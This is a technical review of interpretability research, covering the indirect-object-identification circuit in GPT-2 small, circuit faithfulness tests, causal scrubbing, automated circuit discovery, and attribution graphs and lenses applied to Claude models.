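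*Interpretability in the Wild* uses sentences like this, generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm could find the right name by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The paper investigates whether the model does something like this, and which attention heads it uses.

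They made corrupted inputs by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repetition, so no answer is clearly right. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output over corrupted sentences from the same template. Every original sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those would have preserved that information.

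### Working back from the answer

The researchers started at the final word, "to", and looked for heads that affect the answer directly. They used path patching, which changes one connection at a time. Patching substantially lowered the logit difference for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). These are the name-copying heads from the patching and ablation studies. They attend mainly to "Mary", and the researchers called them "name movers".

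To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers speculated that these "negative name movers" keep the model from being too confident when it might be wrong.

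The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head determines where to attend by comparing a query vector at its own position with a key vector at each earlier position. The researchers patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four more heads at the final word. These heads attend mainly to the second "John", and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

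These heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the place where it first appeared. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, and measured the logit difference:

| Signal about where the repeated name first appeared | Signal for "John" | Signal for a random name | Signal for "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
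| Reversed | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

Let $p$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 for the three name signals, from left to right. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

with an average error of about 0.3. Both signals matter, but position matters more than twice as much. The model seems to use the distance between the two mentions of "John", because adding words before the sentence made almost no difference.

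The position signal comes from heads at the second "John". Some attend directly to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to the word after it, with help from earlier heads that copy information about "John" one place forward. Altering the position signal in these heads' outputs caused at least 88% of the drop that came from altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names while keeping their positions caused less than 8%. The complete circuit has 26 heads:

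| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a word to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
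| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more to the answer once the name movers are gone |

The researchers were surprised that removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and selected as backups eight heads whose direct effect now exceeded a threshold they acknowledge was arbitrary. Only four of these behave much like name movers in the intact model. Two attend equally to both names, and the other two mostly attend to "John". So the backups are grouped only by their similar effects after the removal, and they may not share a mechanism.

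The 26 heads also can't do the task alone. The researchers left all the MLPs running when they tested the circuit. When they removed every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The circuit explains how information moves between words, but not what the MLPs do to it.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

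*Interpretability in the Wild* proposed three tests for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after ablating every head outside $C$, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit without a set of heads $K$.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so this difference should be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It was 0.46. The circuit's logit difference was therefore 3.10, or 87% of the model's.

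**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when they lose the same heads. For every set $K$ in the circuit, this should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

For example, a proposed circuit that includes only one input of an OR gate is perfectly faithful but fails this test, because without that input the model still gets the answer right but the circuit doesn't.

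There are too many sets of heads to test them all, so the researchers first tried random sets and whole classes of heads, for which the differences were small. They then searched for the worst sets by repeatedly adding whichever of a few candidate heads had the largest effect on the difference. The largest difference they found was 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Something outside the circuit can evidently produce much of the logit difference when certain heads are missing. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, so the researchers couldn't work out what they had left out of the circuit.

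**Minimality** requires every head $v$ to make a difference in some situation. For each one, there should be a set $K$ of other heads for which this is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The test removes the set $K$ first because a head's effect may be hidden while similar heads are still working. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing head 7.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24, or by 19% of the model's normal value. Every head could change it by at least 1%, but removing either of two backup heads lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the researcher chooses the $K$ that makes each head look most important.

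A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. The researchers kept 13 of the full circuit's 26 heads, leaving out the backups, the negative name movers and a few others. This smaller circuit's average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. One likely reason is that it leaves out both heads that raise the logit difference and heads that lower it, so the effects of leaving them out partly cancel. Removing the two negative name movers from the full circuit raises its logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07. Removing random sets of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, although the gaps for the worst sets found by search were similarly large in both circuits.

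The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model works by ruling out whichever name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. As a control, they inserted the same sentence about John. The error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. This supports the idea that the model relies on repetition, though the researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

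### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the researchers have found the right parts, but not whether they are right about what each part computes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the IOI team worked, describes a stricter test. A precise hypothesis about what each part computes implies that some activations are interchangeable. The test swaps all of them at once and measures how much performance drops.

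Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to detect whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their results, and part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works like this:

1. Start at the output and work back. D may come from any input with the same answer, so choose one at random, such as (8, 0, 4).
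2. To compute D for that input, take A from any input whose first number is also greater than 3, and B from any input whose second number is not.
3. Take C, and every other input to A and B that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, from random examples.
4. Run the network with all these replacements, repeat with new random choices, and average the loss.

The result is a percentage:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

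where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the right answers are shuffled. A correct and complete hypothesis should score about 100%, because none of the exchanges should matter.

The table of position and name signals contains a one-step version of this test. If the S-inhibition heads passed on only the position of the first "John", replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with different names in the same places would not change the logit difference. The replacement lowered it from 3.55 to 2.45, so the hypothesis must also include the name.

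Redwood tried the full method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two versions of its hypothesis scored 88% and 84%, and a more specific version that combined them scored 72%. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the standard explanation recovered 35% of performance. The score rose to 86% after the researchers added details to the explanation, such as heads that match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

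Variengien, a member of the IOI team, applied causal scrubbing to the name circuit, again letting the MLPs run normally. One of the method's creators later called the team's results on this task "mediocre". By then this researcher doubted that anyone could find very faithful explanations of anything larger than a toy model, and said causal scrubbing had helped persuade the team to leave interpretability. A commenter on the original post worried instead that the test was too strict about what counts as a real circuit.

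A score below 100% is also hard to interpret. The same creator wrote of the published results, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. A high score can also mislead. If a hypothesis omits the negative name movers, scrubbing removes their harmful effect, and the improvement can hide other omissions. The test also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data.

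### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding the name circuit took a lot of manual patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works back through the network, replacing one connection at a time with its value on a corrupted input. ACDC permanently removes a connection if replacing it increases the difference between the network's output probabilities and the original ones by less than a chosen threshold. For a task in which GPT-2 small completes a date with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the name task, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low. The results also depended heavily on the metric and the corrupted inputs. Conmy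 and colleagues point out that the manual circuits they used as the right answers probably contain mistakes too.

### How much the score depends on the test

The 87% faithfulness score for the name circuit depends on the measurement method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with other reasonable methods, and some scores were above 100% or below 0%. The original study described the circuit as a set of connections at particular words, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues consider ablating the connections at those words the closest match to the original hypothesis, and when they did this, the median score was well over 100%. Scores fell when they ablated at every word and rose when they used more corrupted sentences to calculate the averages.

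The circuit's score also depends on whether results are combined across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 80%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The original study used the first method, and the second gives the name circuit a substantially higher score.

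The scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can have a good average score without reproducing the model's behavior on most prompts, because scores that are far too high can offset scores that are far too low.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the question, and they don't conclude that the circuit is wrong. Their example is a tiny transformer made by converting a known program into weights. One of its connections carries only the positions of the words. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection, but replacing its value with the value from another input leaves the positions unchanged, so the circuit can omit it. Likewise, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the name circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while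 mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and asks only how the model chooses between the two names.

That is a good reason to use different ablations for different questions, but it doesn't explain why the score should depend on the number of corrupted sentences or the order of averaging. Li and Janson offer a partial remedy with optimal ablation, which removes the need to choose an arbitrary replacement value. They report that it also finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods.

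### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The researchers allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** Once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
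- **Minimality:** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. The name circuit failed all three, and researchers could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the original minimality result, which concerned whole heads, because an important head can have unimportant connections.

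The equivalence test is very demanding. A circuit that recovered exactly 87% of the logit difference on every prompt would closely and consistently approximate the model, but it would fail the test because it would never do better than the model. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. The circuit is neither complete nor as small as it could be, but its performance is not due to chance.

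The removal result is weaker evidence than the faithfulness result. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, removing the name circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. They concluded that damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

### Several circuits that all pass

More than one circuit could pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined this in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check for each of the two combinations that make XOR true.

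The researchers found 85 different circuits within the network that gave the right answer every time. On average, each allowed about 536 different interpretations of what its neurons compute. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched them perfectly in an interchange test. There were 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network, and both algorithms had perfect matches.

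Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because less of the network was available for each task, but didn't reduce it to one.

The paper considers the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Wu and colleagues gave a similar defence in the dispute over the subspace illusion. By that standard, the name circuit has some value because it predicted that repeating both names would cause errors. But two explanations can agree on every input tested so far and differ on a new one, so anyone who relies on an explanation in unfamiliar situations still has a reason to care which is right.

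These networks are also far simpler than GPT-2, and the search for circuits required only that a circuit give the right output. The completeness test might have rejected many of the 85 circuits, since it also compares the circuit with the network after the same parts are removed from both. Nobody can enumerate the circuits in GPT-2 small to see how many would pass.

### What later work has changed

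Research in 2026 has changed the account of the backup heads most. Ahmad and colleagues attribute most apparent self-repair to a loss of existing opposition. They describe the negative name mover 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word that earlier components are promoting if that word has already appeared in the text. After the original researchers removed the name movers, 10.7 would have had less to suppress, which would explain why it stopped opposing the right name.

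The label "backup" is also misleading for heads 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so removing any of the three can't change what they write to the stream. Ahmad and colleagues excluded both heads for this reason. The heads' output may still count for more after the removal, when the model rescales the stream.

Some evidence suggests that the broad outline also holds beyond GPT-2 small. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied six models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In each one it found small subspaces of the activations that could reverse the model's choice of name, both at the second mention of the repeated name and at the end of the sentence. On its scale, 1 means the model reliably chooses the right name, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. Removing the subspace at the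 second mention lowered the score to 0.52 in GPT-2 small but left it at 0.76 or higher in the other five models, where researchers had to remove both subspaces to bring it close to chance. The larger models may have more than one route for this information, so the locations seem to carry over better than the exact circuit.

Other work examines whether the circuit explains the model's mistakes. A circuit that reproduces only the model's right answers might do the task well but use a different method from the model's. *Interpretability in the Wild* counted an answer as right if "Mary" scored higher than "John", which left very few errors to study. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got only 79.7% of the prompts right, probably because the right name had to score higher than every other word, not just the other name. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses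 the name circuit as a test case for whether circuits account for errors like these.

The circuit is also now too well known to be a reliable test of automated interpretability. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit's main classes of heads from memory, although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. If an AI agent reports finding this circuit, researchers have to check whether it ran the experiments or recalled the paper.

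## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The name circuit in GPT-2 small explains how attention heads move information between words, but it leaves the MLPs unexplained. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that instead breaks the MLPs' work down into readable features, takes the attention patterns as given, and graphs how those features led to one particular word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

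### A substitute for the MLPs

An SAE can show which concepts are present at one point in a network, but not how an MLP turns some concepts into others. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

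$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The training loss is similar to an SAE's, but its error term covers the predicted MLP outputs of all layers.

Features that write to many layers make the results easier to read, because models often amplify the same signal over several consecutive layers and a single feature can represent all of those steps. On one analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

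The CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. To test how well CLTs work on their own, the researchers replaced the MLPs in a smaller 18-layer model with CLTs. On words that the original model predicted correctly but without great confidence, the best CLT version chose the same word 50% of the time.

That isn't close enough to explain individual answers, so for each prompt they build a corrected version, the "local replacement model". They add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs (the error term) at every layer and position. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but this isn't evidence that the CLT is accurate, because the error terms supply whatever it misses.

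### Building and simplifying the graph

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the contribution of one feature to another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature $s$. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well the output of $s$ matches what the target $t$ reads, summed over every path between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming contributions.

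An attribution graph has nodes for active features, input tokens, error terms and likely output tokens, and its connections show how much each node contributes to another. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2. If another feature contributes −0.5 and an error term contributes 0.7, the total is 2.2, and "Texas" has an activation of 2.2 if its threshold is lower than that. Error terms have no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't show what produced them.

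Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the contributions and scale those into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if "Texas" supplies half of the input to "Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.4 on "Austin" through "Texas". The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

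Researchers then group the remaining features by hand into "supernodes". When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for a made-up organisation, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for that prompt, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode. No automatic method they tried could handle the full range of groupings they needed.

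The labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes labeling addition features when they relied on example texts alone. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected a 6 being added to a 9. They could correct this by testing each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but researchers can't test a feature for a concept like "harmful request" on every relevant input.

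### Testing the graph in the real model

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers test it by changing features inside Haiku itself. They finalize the feature labels and groups before they see the results.

An intervention on a CLT feature needs a range of layers, because the feature writes to many of them. Adding its direction at every layer during an ordinary run could count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the real model the change in layer 2 is what causes the change in layer 3. An addition at layer 2 would already produce the change in layer 3, and an addition there would double it. The researchers therefore use "constrained patching":

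1. Run the prompt normally and record the activations.
2. Multiply the chosen feature's activation by some factor, and calculate how this changes the MLP outputs it writes to, up to a chosen last layer.
3. Hold the MLP outputs at those values up to that layer, and let the later layers respond as usual.

The choice of the intervention's last layer determines what the experiment tests. Suppose that in the graph A excites B, B excites C, and C makes the model write a word. If B reads from the residual stream within the intervention's range, suppressing A will always lower B by the amount in the graph, because the intervention repeats the same calculation. The experiment therefore tests only the effects on C and on the word. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

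The researchers typically try several choices for the last layer of an intervention and report the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changes too little, so they set them to a negative multiple of their normal value instead. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. Both choices make a large effect easier to find, so a fair control would need the same search over layers and the same intervention strengths.

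### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out "Texas" first, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then both promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin", which would be the memorised link.

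The researchers first suppressed one group at a time by setting it to −2 times its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" also shut down "Texas", and the most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" left "Texas" active, and Haiku's top answer became "Texas". So one group seems to supply the place and the other the type of answer.

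They then replaced "Texas" with another place. To find features for "California", they built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They put those features into the Dallas prompt while suppressing the ones for "Texas", and did the same for four other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results, with strengths relative to each group's activation on its own prompt:

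| Replacement for "Texas" | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Austin | 98% |
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is strong evidence that Haiku doesn't rely only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. If it did, we wouldn't expect changing the state to produce the matching capital. General disruption is also a poor explanation, because it wouldn't produce the right capital five times out of five.

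The experiment doesn't rule out a memorised link alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku uses both, and the swaps don't measure how much each contributes to the normal answer. Swapping in places outside the United States also required four times the strength, which suggests that they fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

Another possibility is that the "California" features partly represent the answer, "Sacramento". The researchers found these features in a graph traced back from that word, so the graph is more likely to include features that promote it. However, they put the features that most obviously promote "Sacramento" in a separate group. A stronger test would use the same "California" features in a question about something else, such as the state's largest city.

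A random control would also help. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes one that would suit this experiment, a random set with the same number of features in each layer as the chosen set and none from the labelled groups.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised until the last word and only then looked for a rhyme, or it might have chosen "rabbit" earlier and written the line to fit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers expected improvisation and set out to show that the model didn't plan.

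When they traced back from "rabbit", they found important features at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" ones later promoted the final word. The researchers changed the features at the line break, kept the words "His hunger was like a starving", and looked at how Haiku would finish the line:

| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
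|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and add an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% |

If Haiku were purely improvising, features at the line break might still affect the last word, but they shouldn't change the words leading up to it. The researchers tested this by having Haiku continue from "His hunger was". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", so the planned word had influenced the words before it.

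The researchers also tested whether the location of the intervention mattered. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green", a planned word from another poem, at each token in turn. The line ended in "green" only when they intervened at the line break. This shows that the same intervention elsewhere doesn't simply make Haiku write "green" at the next opportunity.

Another rival explanation is that the added feature sets the subject of the line rather than its last word. When Haiku rewrote the whole second line with "green" added, the line ended in "green" in 73% of 500 samples, but some of the other lines put the word in the middle, as in "debating whether it was green or red". In a wider test, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. One of the lines they present as a success ends in "hare", which fits a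 change of subject better than a change of ending. The rhyme swap is harder to explain that way, because the researchers added only a sound and got endings with that sound, such as "chimpanzee" and "flea".

Haiku represents several candidate words in advance, and these influence the line but don't fully determine its ending. In 500 unaltered samples of the second line, "rabbit" came last only 22% of the time, while "habit" and "it" each came last 34%. The experiments on couplets in Qwen3 models and Claude Opus also found early signals that affect a later rhyme, and Anthropic's 2026 study of unspoken concepts tested for such an effect again with a swap.

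### How often it works

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Haiku didn't plan or the CLT had no features for the words it planned, and the graphs can't show which explanation is right.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes its published cases as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in particular examples. It also calls them a biased sample, because they include only what the tools could reveal. The method's success rate of about a quarter of prompts therefore doesn't estimate how often Haiku reasons in two steps or plans ahead. The Dallas result would stand even if the method had failed on every other prompt.

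Some kinds of prompt are especially hard:

- Prompts of more than about a hundred tokens were beyond the method at the time.
- Prompts with obscure names or garbled text produce graphs full of error terms. On a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.
- The graphs show only active features, so they don't explain why a model failed to do something, such as refuse a harmful request.

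The biggest gap in the graph is attention. The graph includes the information that a head moves, but not why the head attended to that position. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a direct connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, but omits the step in which the model looks up what followed "Aunt" last time, as induction heads do.

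The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to search separately for features that marked the correct option. They found three that seemed to do so, and interventions confirmed that these affected the answer.

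Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining attention by pairs of features, one at the position a head attends from and one at the position it attends to. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the behaviour may be spread over several heads. An attribution graph would miss most of the main finding about the name circuit, which was why heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

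### When the substitute takes a different route

A CLT can predict every MLP output accurately and still compute it differently from the model. Suppose a model computes "Texas" in layer 5, and layer 10 uses "Texas" to produce "Austin". If Dallas and Texas nearly always appear together in the training text, the CLT could learn a "Dallas" feature in layer 1 that predicts layer 10's output directly. The prediction would be right, but the graph would show a shortcut that the model doesn't have. Some of the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Haiku's graph could have arisen this way.

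Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible real case. The 18-layer model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which the two concepts reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT reduced all the "Copenhagen" steps to features in layer 1, so its graph did not show this interaction. If the interaction also happens in the model itself, the CLT's simpler graph is wrong about how the model gets its answer.

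To test more widely whether the graphs matched the real model, the researchers removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. They also made the same interventions in the local replacement model and the real one, and compared the resulting changes layer by layer. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions.

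So the graphs predict nearby effects fairly well, but effects through long chains much less well. The clean results for Dallas and the rhyme are consistent with this, since those experiments changed whole groups of features strongly and checked for a broad effect. They could succeed even if many individual connections in the graph were wrong.

Interventions sometimes contradict a graph. Haiku normally declines to answer questions about people it doesn't recognise. According to one graph, activating an "unknown names" feature should have made it decline a question about a familiar person, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues say such failures were uncommon in their case studies.

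### Checks on other models

A mechanism that researchers already understand is a good test of attribution graphs, because they can compare the graph with the earlier account. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Michael Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier years.

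Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, built a graph for the 1711 prompt, and selected the features with the largest direct effects on the likeliest answers. It then varied the starting year and measured which years each feature promoted. Several of the most influential features promoted larger numbers, and their top examples were often places where a larger number came next. Goodfire used this method to find relevant parts without the custom experiments that Hanna and colleagues needed.

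The match was only partial, though:

- The feature with the largest effect on "18" strongly promoted numbers above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after 90, so by itself it doesn't compare two numbers.
- Another feature had an effect only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general rule.
- One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.
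- Others promoted even numbers or multiples of 5, with no clear counterpart in the earlier account.

Goodfire notes that it chose all the features from a single prompt, and that averaging over many prompts might have given a cleaner result. The analysis considered each feature separately, so the features might still combine into a proper comparison. It also included no interventions and looked only at features on the final token. It supports the claim that CLTs find relevant features, but provides little evidence about whether the connections between them are right.

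Researchers have since applied the method to models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses separate transcoders for each layer of Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both text and pictures, and still relies on human experts to extract the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds graphs for image generators and compares features chosen from the graphs with features chosen simply because they tend to be active together. Both sets were used to try to correct the model's assumptions about colour without ruining the object in the picture. On the generator SD3.5-medium, the features from the graph succeeded more often and ruined fewer objects, though they still destroyed a third of them. This is evidence that the graph's connections add something beyond which features are active together.

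## Unspoken intermediate concepts in Claude: a 2026 case

An attribution graph depends on a trained substitute for the model's MLPs, and researchers have to label and group its features by hand. In the spider study, researchers instead read concepts directly from the residual stream and labeled them with words from the model's vocabulary. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the study in July 2026 as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

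### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads an activation as if the remaining layers added nothing. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what those layers usually do with it. If a researcher nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final residual stream changes at that position and at later ones. For a small enough nudge, the changes are proportional to it, and a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian describes them. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

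$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last steps, which are the final rescaling, the unembedding matrix and the conversion of scores into probabilities:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

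This gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on.

Averaging across passages separates a concept from how the model uses it in a particular passage. Suppose a nudge along some direction raises the scores of "spider" by 2 and "eight" by 3 in a passage about legs. In another passage, the same nudge raises "spider" by 2 and lowers "eight" by 3. On average, the nudge raises "spider" by 2 and does not change "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

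The tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's final output, tends to skip such intermediate steps. For example, one question required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. On six sets of prompts with known unspoken steps, the J-lens found the steps more reliably than either older lens, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two-step factual questions.

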